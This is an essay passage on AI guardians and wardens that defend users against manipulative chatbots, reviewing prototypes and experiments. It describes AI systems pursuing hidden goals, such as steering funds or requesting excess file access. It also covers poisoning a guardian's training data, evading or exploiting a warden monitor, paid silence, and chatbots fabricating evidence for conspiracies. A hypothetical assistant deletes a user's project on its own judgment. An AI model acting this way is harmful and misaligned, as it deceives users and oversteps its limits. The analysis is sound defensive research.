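Several critics attacked the idea that training can give a model a fixed identity. A language model first learns to predict documents by all kinds of writers. This pre-training produces a predictive model called a base model, as Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog. Later training makes the model usually write as one character. The critics think this character is superficial, so some text will always make the model drop it. An attacker facing a personal guardian might pose as a new source of information about the user's personality, or teach the guardian a "better" way to reflect on her preferences, rather than issue stern commands.

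*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives this objection some experimental support. The researchers recorded the internal activity of chatbots playing hundreds of character types, and found that the main dimension of variation measures how far a model has moved from its default assistant character. Pushing models along this dimension changed how readily they took on other roles and how often role-play jailbreaks succeeded. The researchers concluded that training after the base-model stage ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

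Branwen replies that his guardian's identity would come from much more training on a single person, and that it would ask that person when unsure. His prototype's gigabyte of text is roughly 250 million tokens. If the base model had trained on ten trillion tokens, his own writing would amount to one part in 40,000. He expects generated commentary and daily use to bring a user's total into the billions, and how firmly a model holds a character also depends on things other than the amount of text. Somebody would have to attack a finished guardian to find out how firmly it holds its user's character.

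Other readers expected imitation to become flattery. One had trained models to match his own behaviour and couldn't distinguish a model that shared his goals from one that just agreed with him. He imagined an assistant that deletes a project from his computer because it predicts that he will never finish it and needs the space. Even if the prediction were right, he would still want the project. Branwen's rule that the guardian should ask when uncertain doesn't help if the guardian is certain. Branwen does require a guardian to help its user develop her ideals, and a few readers suggested doing this with a second model that argues against her plans. That would protect her better than a model that only imitates her, but the second model would need standards she doesn't already have.

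A user's preferences can also conflict. A woman addicted to sports betting may want better odds but also want to stop. Someone with doubts about a marriage may want help committing to it one month and help leaving it the next. A supporter of the proposal replied that users could customize their guardians, refine how the models represent them over time and share advice with one another, and that companies could build in firm limits. He admitted that this wouldn't solve everything. Firm limits would also contradict Branwen, who doesn't want a company's rules in a user's guardian to steer her. His version would serve a gambler's impulse to bet as faithfully as her resolution to stop, and readers noted that a model of a successful scammer would help him scam.

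Guardians could still fall behind attackers. Branwen expects them to keep up through regular upgrades and because defenders generally have an advantage. But he estimates that openly available models trail the best private ones by 6 to 12 months, which he cites as a reason to expect capable attackers everywhere. His prototype needs a model whose weights he can change, so it would start with the same delay. A supporter replied that individuals don't need the strongest model available, and that extra filters on a guardian's input and output could help. This seems right for mass-produced scams. However, Christiano's parity argument requires a defender about as sophisticated as the attacker, so it is less reassuring for someone targeted by a well-funded opponent.

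### Dedicated servers and attestation

A guardian would hold more private information than any email account. Branwen rejects ordinary cloud services partly because of the third-party doctrine, the American legal rule that people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a company. He also doubts that many people could run a guardian at home, where electricity is limited, the Internet connection is slow and often down, and relatives or thieves can reach the machine. He therefore expects guardians to run on dedicated, tamper-proof servers in data centres. Users would connect over encrypted links, check each server by attestation, and sometimes reinstall its software.

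Attestation is a way for a computer to prove to a distant user which software it has loaded. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a security chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The user's device sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash.
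4. The device checks the signature against the certificate, and compares the hash with the one it expects.

The random number prevents an impostor from replaying an old answer. If everything matches and the chip is secure, the user knows that a genuine chip loaded exactly the program she expected. She can then send data that only this program can decrypt.

But attestation proves only which program is running, so it would also succeed for a provider's program that favours an advertiser. Branwen suggests that the startup could publish most or all of its software, which would let outsiders inspect a program and compute its hash themselves. They couldn't inspect the weights in the same way, and a guardian's weights change whenever it learns, so nobody could publish a hash for them in advance. If the training were exactly repeatable, a second server could recompute the weights from the log and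 compare them with the guardian's. A match would show that the guardian had learned from the log, whatever the log contained.

Attestation also only partly answers an objection about the cloud. One critic pointed out that most home computers can't run a strong model, so people would rely on servers that an attacker could shut down, removing their defences, or hack, turning those defences against them. Another reader replied by citing secure hardware of the kind Branwen wants, and hoped that competing providers would improve it. Such hardware makes it harder to run altered software unnoticed, but it can't keep a server online. A user who keeps her own copy of the log could at least rebuild her guardian with another provider.

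Branwen tells designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026. He would sell it first to executives, researchers and others who can afford it, then bring out cheaper versions. He cites an estimate that the algorithms behind language models became about three times as efficient each year in 2024 and 2025. If the price fell at that rate, $1,000 would become about $37 after three years. Attackers' costs would fall too, and people like his great-aunt would have no guardian during those years.

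### Content that trains the guardian

The guardian trains on Branwen's log, which includes documents the guardian has taken in. This suggests a danger that his critics only touched on. Because the weights are part of the trusted computing base, anyone who can get text into the training data can modify that base.

In 1977 Kenneth Biba published a security model that protects the integrity of information, as a counterpart to Bell and LaPadula's model, which protects its secrecy. Under Biba's rule, a program s may read a file o only if I(o) ≥ I(s), where I is the integrity level, so that unreliable data can't corrupt a reliable program. Any guardian that reads strangers' emails breaks this rule. A frozen model without a memory at least starts afresh in the next session, while a continually trained one keeps a trace of the email in its weights.

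The attack doesn't have to look like prompt injection. Suppose the insurer mentions in every newsletter that its customer "prefers to renew early and avoid paperwork". The sentence contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would pass it. But a model trained to predict text about her may learn it as a fact about her. When the renewal offer arrives, the copies of the model all predict that she would accept, so the guardian doesn't ask her. Researchers have already planted false memories in commercial assistants. A user can read and delete a stored memory, but she can't do this with a change spread across billions of weights.

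Two findings that Branwen cites for other purposes make this more worrying. Developers can implant facts in a model by training it on invented documents, if the documents are plausible. Models can also fail to learn the negations in their training text ("negation neglect"). A guardian that labelled the newsletter false before training on it might therefore still learn the claim.

The most direct defence is to train the guardian only to predict words the user wrote herself. The guardian could still read the newsletter before predicting her reply, but it would no longer adjust its weights to predict the newsletter's own sentences. Strangers would then have to persuade the user to write something that the guardian learns from. This is slower and less certain, though manipulators already try to do it.

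Branwen notes that removing something from a trained model is difficult, but the software could train a new model from the log and skip the suspect entries. Someone would first have to notice the problem. One way would be to keep last year's guardian, give it and the current one the same emails, and show the user where their verdicts differ. Only she could tell whether the newsletters had changed her guardian or she had changed her mind for good reasons.

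A personally trained guardian has one security advantage over a model that millions of people share, because an attacker can't rent the private guardian to test his drafts on. He could try to build a substitute by training a model on the user's public writing. This would be easiest against people who have published a great deal, such as Branwen.

Another reader of the essay proposed limiting the damage by dividing the twin into what he called partials, each with its own data and powers. The shopping partial, for example, couldn't agree to a legal settlement. A poisoned newsletter might then reach the partial that handles the user's household bills without affecting the one that handles her savings. But she would lose some of what made the twin attractive, which was its knowledge of her whole life.

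### Warnings and records instead of imitation

Forethought's guardian angels would act more like a relative looking out for the user than a copy of her. They would watch for common legal, financial, privacy and personal mistakes, and for signs that she is tired or rushed. Depending on the risk, a guardian might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question, or give an explicit warning with its reasons. It could also alert someone she trusts, if she has chosen that option. One suggested first product would catch heated emails before she sends them.

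This guardian aims at what the gambler will endorse later, so it can disagree with what she wants now. It could ask whether she really means to place another bet tonight. In a related sketch for choosing online content, Forethought suggests having people rate items a few days after seeing them and combining those ratings with occasional interviews and other data. Delayed ratings probably reflect what someone values better than clicks do, though Forethought concedes that people may struggle to judge this even in retrospect.

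Someone must decide what counts as a mistake. Forethought recognizes that users may find such a guardian paternalistic, and proposes describing the product as "catching silly mistakes", which would make it sound less intrusive without reducing its influence. It also warns of "fallen angels", closely related systems that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A bad judgment by the guardian does less damage than one by a twin that acts for the user, because the guardian mostly warns and leaves the decision to her. False alarms could still drive users away, since Forethought expects them to tolerate a constant companion only if it is highly reliable.

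In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that engineers are good at keeping systems available and are working on keeping data confidential, but have never properly solved integrity, which means keeping data accurate and complete. Personal assistants therefore act on wrong or outdated information about their users, who have no standard way to correct it. Branwen's encrypted servers mainly address confidentiality, and would protect a log whether or not its data had been poisoned.

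Schneier proposes to keep each person's data in a store separate from any AI. Different models could use it, and the user could choose which parts each one sees, withdraw access, and check who had looked at what. The store would have to prove to others, such as a bank considering a loan, that its data was accurate. It would also have to resist both attempts to read the data and "write attacks", in which an adversary adds to it or changes it. Schneier has a stake in the idea because he is working on this kind of technology at a company called Inrupt.

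Such a store would record the insurer's claim about early renewals as an entry with a source, and the customer could delete it. Schneier argues that AI can't easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it uses. This seems too hopeful, because a model can mislead someone with accurate facts by choosing which ones to mention. Some entries are also easier to verify than others. A bank can confirm an account balance, but only the customer can confirm that she trusts her broker, and the broker may have talked her into it. Schneier would also let the store hold conclusions that other systems have drawn about her, and perhaps the weights of a personal model, which she couldn't correct line by line.

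## The warden experiment: an AI that warns users during a conversation

Forethought's guardian angels are only a sketch, and Branwen's twin is an early prototype. In 2026, researchers tested something simpler on real users. While a person talked to an AI, a second language model, called a warden, monitored the conversation and sent the person notes about possible manipulation. The warden is an advisory guardian, and the other AI can't see its notes.

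### Four decisions

The researchers recruited 120 people, and each of them talked through four decisions with an AI. In two of the conversations the AI had a hidden goal, and in the other two it advised honestly. The goal depended on the AI's role. As a member of a hiring committee, it pushed a weaker candidate who was its former colleague. As a broker, it steered people toward the fund that earned it the highest fees. As a co-worker, it pressed them to back a risky plan before a board meeting when a safer one was available. As a coding assistant, it used a series of small yes-or-no requests to get access to their entire home directory, when the website they were building needed only one folder. The researchers counted a conversation as a success when the participant made the right decision.

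The manipulator achieved its hidden goal in 65.4% of the manipulative conversations without a warden and in 30.4% with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the manipulator.

When the researchers tested each decision separately, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four, with p-values below 0.004. In the fourth, the p-value was 0.0985, so a drop at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the warden had no effect. Each test used only about 60 manipulative conversations, and a test that small can easily miss a moderate benefit.

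### Weaker models as wardens

The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations between language models, covering 14 decisions. A strong model played the manipulator, and a weaker one, given an invented personality, played the target. In one scenario, a stranger posing as a researcher asks a gatekeeper for classified files. In another, a senior doctor presses a hospital administrator to move a board member's spouse up the queue.

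In these simulations, the warden was instructed to warn the user about false urgency, appeals to guilt, suspicious claims, attempts to get around procedures, and pressure that grows after the user resists. It was to stay silent about routine requests and speculative concerns. Each warning gave a risk level, medium or high, and recommended one concrete action in two or three sentences.

The manipulator reached its goal in 34.7% of simulated conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden's capability made surprisingly little difference. The manipulator's success rate was 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated person, 12.8% with a mid-range model, and 10.8% with a model as capable as the manipulator. In the GPT family, the weakest warden was GPT-4o mini, which advised a simulated person played by the same model, while GPT-5.4 played the manipulator.

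Christiano's parity argument requires a defender about as sophisticated as the attacker, but these numbers suggest that a much less sophisticated one may be enough. One likely reason is that the warden has an easier job than the person it advises. It doesn't have to negotiate, stay polite or reach a decision, and its instructions describe what pressure looks like. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was one of the two models that best balanced stopping manipulators with leaving honest advisers alone. A user who ran such a warden on her laptop wouldn't have to send her conversations to another company.

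General suspicion explains part of the effect. Telling the simulated people to be on guard, with no warden present, was competitive with using a warden, though several wardens did better. The warden's explanations also mattered. The manipulator succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could send only a bare notice of risk than when it could explain what was wrong.

The warden also narrowed the gap between vulnerable and resistant personalities. Depending on the simulated person's personality, the manipulator succeeded in 24.5% to 50% of conversations without a warden, and in 9.9% to 16% with one. Christiano expected protection to vary between people, but here the most vulnerable personalities gained the most. Whether this holds for humans is uncertain, because the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than the real participants did. The researchers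 recommend using the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people give in.

### A manipulator that doesn't know about the warden

The manipulating model was instructed to persuade the other party, sound natural and keep its replies short. Its instructions didn't mention a warden, and the simulated people were instructed never to reveal the private advice, so the manipulator had no reason to hide its tactics from a third reader.

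This makes the result for weak wardens much less reassuring. A weak model can spot crude guilt-tripping and invented deadlines in messages written without a warden in mind. But the wardens in the simulations were commercial or downloadable models, so an attacker who knew about them could test his messages on the same models. He could also hide instructions to the warden in his messages.

A manipulator might even exploit the warnings. Suppose a broker wants his client to buy the Harbor fund, which pays him well, although the Anchor fund has the better expected return. He pushes Anchor with fake deadlines and heavy flattery. The warden warns the client that the broker is pushing Anchor, so the client buys Harbor. This attack is hypothetical, but one of the warden's actual false alarms suggests it could work. In an honest conversation about these two funds, the warden told a participant that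 the other party kept emphasizing Anchor and was asking leading questions. A warden that compared the funds would be harder to exploit this way than one that mainly looks for pressure.

The 30.4% is therefore best read as the success rate of a manipulator that doesn't try to get past the warden. That may be the right figure for ordinary sales tactics. To measure how often a determined attacker would succeed, the researchers would have to tell the manipulator about the warden and reward it for succeeding anyway.

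### What honest advisers lose

The warden also lowered honest assistants' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Ordinary advice triggered some of its false alarms. When an honest colleague pointed out obstacles to the risky board plan and called the other plan smaller but certain, the warden warned that he was steering the participant. It raised a similar alarm when an honest committee member expressed doubts about a candidate right after the participant had chosen her.

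Not all of the 8.6-point difference represents harm. In the file-access task, an honest coding assistant asked for the website folder, and the warden suggested sharing only the files it needed. Choosing that narrower option counted against the assistant, even though it was sensible. If half of the roughly 240 honest conversations had a warden, the difference is only about ten conversations, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

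Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Let p be the share of a user's conversations that are manipulative, and let r be how many times more a successful manipulation costs her than a failure to benefit from honest advice. The warden prevents 0.350 successful manipulations per manipulative conversation and spoils 0.086 good outcomes per honest one. It pays when

0.350 × p × r > 0.086 × (1 − p)

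which is the same as

p > 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.350r)

The simulations give a less favourable answer, because the warden prevented only 22.3 manipulations per 100 there and spoiled 14.8 honest outcomes.

| Cost of a manipulation relative to a lost honest outcome | Break-even share, human participants | Break-even share, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| 10 times | 1 in 42 | 1 in 16 |
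| 100 times | 1 in 408 | 1 in 152 |

For most people, fewer than one adviser in five is secretly working against them. If one in a hundred is, then 10 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and the warden prevents 3 or 4 successful manipulations while spoiling about 85 honest outcomes. The warden is therefore worth using only if a successful manipulation does at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled honest outcome. It probably does when a stranger asks for someone's savings or access to their computer, but probably not when a chatbot recommends a restaurant.

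A user could therefore switch the warden on only for decisions about money, passwords and contracts. Its designers could also make it warn less often. In the simulations, the warden issued more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulators as about honest advisers. But its medium-risk warnings were 15 percentage points more common in honest conversations, so a medium-risk warning was weak evidence that the adviser was honest. Removing those warnings would probably spare many honest advisers, but it would also let through any manipulation they would have stopped.

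### A fixed warning

A much simpler intervention may provide a large part of the same protection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text that participants read before talking to a chatbot. The text said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

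In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Both chatbots had instructions to change the participants' minds. Among people who saw no warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. Warnings reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

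The warden cut the manipulator's success by 54%, which is close to Orchinik and Rand's 48%, but the two figures measure different things. The warden's participants made a single choice, while Orchinik and Rand's rated their political attitudes. Only an experiment that gave some people the text and others a warden could show how much the second model adds. The animated-dog experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues came closest. Its advance briefing had no significant effect, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one Orchinik and Rand found.

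The fixed text has a great security advantage because it contains almost nothing to attack. It doesn't process the conversation, so no message can alter it, and it collects no information about the user. If a provider removed it for a favoured advertiser, anyone could see that it was missing.

The warning text has a weakness: it treats honest and manipulative chatbots alike. Encouragingly, people's trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly after the warning, but every chatbot in both experiments was trying to persuade. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether the text also makes people resist accurate corrections or good advice. Its effect may also fade with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this decline. A warden that warns users only occasionally might keep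 their attention for longer, but the researchers who built it didn't follow people over weeks.

### Labels taken from the manipulator's plan

The largest reported reduction comes from DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as overwork, meeting people through paid services, or trusting companies with their data. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden aim in every conversation. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

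For the first three exchanges, everyone saw an ordinary chat window. Then 238 participants got a mandatory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might influence the reader, and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, showed how many replies had used such tactics. An earlier prototype had kept all of this in a permanent side panel, but the twelve people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

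Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. With the labels, participants also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Yet they offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. As with the animated dog, people could be harder to influence without openly objecting.

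But DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans rather than detecting manipulation itself. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic and hidden aim it would use, which a real manipulator won't do. The researchers had tried using a language model to classify the replies instead, but it failed. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and reached a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, while the model reached at most 0.11 with them.

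The experiment therefore shows what is possible with nearly perfect labels, but an actual guardian's labels would be worse. The warden was effective with only the text, perhaps because its task was easier. It only had to judge whether something was wrong and what to do about it, while the classifier had to identify specific tactics and aims. A guardian's designers may do better to offer rough warnings than to promise that it will identify those tactics and aims.

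Nobody can calculate a break-even share for DISARM, because no participant talked to an honest chatbot. One result hints at a downside to the labels, though. After the researchers had explained the deception, people who had used the labels agreed less than before that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. Their average rating fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7, while the average in the group without labels hardly changed. Labels may also reassure people too much. The researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", in which a user keeps talking to a manipulative chatbot because the interface seems to make it safe, when it would be better to leave.

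### Trust in a warden that is wrong or hostile

Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average. This measures how willing they were to rely on it, but doesn't show that they could tell good warnings from bad ones. The false alarms about the board plan and the job candidate sounded as reasonable as the correct warnings. In trusted computing base terms, the warden had become trusted after a few short conversations, but the rating doesn't show whether it was trustworthy.

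A hostile warden could exploit that trust without writing anything false. Suppose its provider has a deal with a broker and instructs the warden to stay silent whenever he is talking. If 10,000 clients discuss their savings with him and his success rate rises from 30.4% back to 65.4%, another 3,500 of them will buy the fund he wants to sell. The rise could be larger, because people who expect a warning may take silence as approval. The experiment did not test this, since participants without a warden knew they had none.

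The warden could also raise false alarms about a rival broker who gives honest advice. Honest advisers already lost 8.6 points to ordinary false alarms, and they would presumably lose more to deliberate ones. How much more depends on why people responded to the warden, and the researchers don't know whether it was the warden's presence, the fact of an alert, or the advice in it. If its presence alone made people careful, a hostile warden could do little to steer them toward a particular choice, but if they were following its advice, it could steer them almost as well as the manipulator did. The simulations suggest it was the advice, but the language models in them obeyed the warden more than people did.

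Unintended bias could have similar effects. The researchers warn that a warden might be more suspicious of some groups or values than of others. A user would have trouble noticing either this bias or a paid silence because she sees only her own conversations. An outside auditor could give the warden the same sales pitch under different brokers' names and count how often it warned about each one.

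## Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs, and into them

A guardian that counters claims has to argue about what is true, while the warden only has to notice that something is wrong with a conversation. If the insurer writes that repair costs in the customer's town have doubled, this guardian answers with its own figures and tries to change her mind. Researchers have tested how well chatbots can argue people out of false beliefs that are very hard to change. They have also tried instructing a chatbot to argue people into false beliefs.

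### The 2024 debunking experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The researchers gave each person's reasons to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to persuade that person out of the belief. The person and the model then talked for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they rated their theory before and after the conversation from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

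Belief fell by about 20% on average. In the first of two experiments, it fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27% of the believers ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The effect was the same size ten days and two months later. Psychologists had often attributed conspiracy beliefs to needs that evidence can't satisfy, such as a need for control. This result suggests that many believers had never heard a good answer to their particular evidence.

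In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. They still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The finding therefore looks sound, though the published figures may change slightly.

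### The same prompt with the target reversed

The three researchers then joined a larger team to test whether the method promotes false beliefs as well as it corrects them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating it between 25 and 75. About half talked to a chatbot that argued against the theory, and the rest to one that argued for it. In three of the four experiments, the two prompts differed only in the side the chatbot had to argue, and both allowed it to invent evidence.

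One participant started out 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. Most people's confidence changed much less, but on average, arguing for a theory raised confidence about as much as arguing against it lowered confidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
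|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

GPT-4o's safety training made almost no difference. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as a version whose safeguards the researchers had trained away. But GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory only about a fifth of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

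A guardian built on a model like GPT-5.2 would give some protection against an owner who rewrites its instructions, but none against one who can retrain its weights or replace the model, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. The model also has to detect that a claim is false. That was easier in this study than it would be for a guardian, because an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and many were famous, whereas nobody has published a rebuttal of the insurer's claim about repair costs.

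Participants couldn't easily tell from the conversation which kind of chatbot they had. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading chatbot as no more biased than the honest one and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The honest chatbot got slightly better ratings when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions. The differences were small or favored the misleading chatbot, so a user's impression of her guardian is poor evidence of whether it is honest. Both kinds of chatbot were also more persuasive to people who trusted AI more, so trusting a guardian makes it more useful if it is honest and more harmful if it isn't.

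The same ability can therefore correct a user or mislead her, depending on a line in a prompt that she never sees. Her safety depends on whoever writes that line, which in most products is the provider. For example, xAI has changed the instructions for Grok, which many people use as a public fact-checker.

A second chatbot could reverse the harm, at least at first, by rebutting the false claims after the misleading conversations. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99% ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to an honest chatbot also got a correction, and it didn't undo the benefit of that conversation.

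But these corrections took place in ideal conditions. Participants had just read a notice that the first chatbot might have lied to them, and the second chatbot had the full transcript, including the first one's secret instructions. Costello and colleagues measured belief only right after the correction, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. They also didn't test a dishonest "correction" after an honest conversation, and it might have worked just as well. A user who gets a second guardian to check the first would still have to know which one to believe.

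### Whether truth persuades better

A defender of countering guardians could reply that true claims usually have more good evidence behind them than false ones, so an honest guardian should win more arguments than a dishonest one of equal skill.

Lying doesn't seem to help a persuader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that a chatbot set up to be as persuasive as possible would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and that 30% of them would be inaccurate. But chatbots that made more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In the conspiracy experiments, Gemini told far more lies than Claude when arguing for the theories but raised belief in them less.

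But truth has an advantage only if false claims persuade people less than true ones, and there is little sign of this either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy proposals, then fact-checked what they wrote. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's information that was wrong had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners who heard false claims also felt they had learned just as much.

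How much it helps a persuader to argue for the truth seems to depend on how sure the listener already is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) combines data from four experiments in which a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. When participants were 50% confident in their own answer, arguing for the right one gave the persuader an advantage of about 1 percentage point. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, because people who were confident in a right answer were hard to talk out of it. This may explain why Costello and colleagues, who deliberately recruited people who were unsure, found no consistent advantage. It is also a problem for guardians, because people are most likely to ask them about things they are unsure of.

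Designers can give truth an advantage over falsehood that people's own judgment doesn't provide. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard version.

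The remaining effect came largely from paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A guardian that secretly favours the insurer could mislead the insurer's customer in the same way, and fact-checking its statements would not reveal this. It could truthfully tell her that storms damaged several homes nearby and that a competitor is slow to pay, but leave out that her current contract runs for another nine days.

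Honest chatbots had a larger effect than misleading ones on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who talked to the honest chatbot moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who talked to the misleading one. The difference was larger when people wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. After honest conversations, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After misleading ones, it rose by at most 9 points, and no model produced a statistically significant increase. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That caution would slow the spread of a falsehood from a misled user to her friends, but it wouldn't protect her when she makes a private decision, such as what to do with her savings.

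### AI against expert persuaders

If a guardian might be on the wrong side, a user could ask a knowledgeable person to argue with it. A study by Hackenburg and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, suggests that this person would be at a disadvantage. In four experiments with 6,923 listeners, the researchers compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

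The debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the coaching didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity from 2016 to 2023 increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

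The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

This suggests a defence that doesn't require a guardian to know what is true. Ordinary code could limit how much text a stranger's chatbot shows the user per minute. This would protect her only partially, since the AI still moved people by about 10 points at human speed, compared with about 14 at full speed. It would also slow down honest advisers with a lot to explain. But the rule is simple enough to verify, and no wording from the chatbot could change the limit. The user would need a similar limit on the guardian itself, because a guardian that answers every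 doubt with 300 words has the same advantage over her.

The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation with a dishonest guardian might therefore do little lasting damage to someone's political opinions. But a guardian talks to its user every day, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations make the effect last. A donation made or a contract signed because of the persuasion also remains in place after the persuasion fades.

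Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute use the same few AI systems, power may shift to the companies that supply them. A supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for.

### AI fact-checks of headlines

An honest guardian can still mislead its user. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw only the headlines, and others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or by people. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

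ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. But it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 of them false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts its overall accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change discernment overall, while the human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points.

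The harm came from particular responses. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took "it is possible" as mild support. A guardian that admits uncertainty can therefore still mislead people if it words the admission badly.

The errors would matter more in an ordinary news feed, where most headlines are true. If 90 of 100 headlines were true, ChatGPT would label 18 true headlines and 9 false ones as false at the experiment's error rates, so two thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. The experiment's 20 true headlines are too few to measure the error rate on them precisely, but even a rate of 10% would make half of those verdicts wrong.

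ChatGPT 3.5 is a very old model, and newer systems do better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested chatbots that could search the web and answer readers' questions about recent headlines. Unlike DeVerna and colleagues, the researchers found that the chatbots helped people tell true headlines from false ones. They suspect that the web search, the recent headlines and the live conversation account for the difference. But wrong verdicts swayed readers in both experiments, so users of a more accurate guardian may be no better at catching its remaining mistakes.

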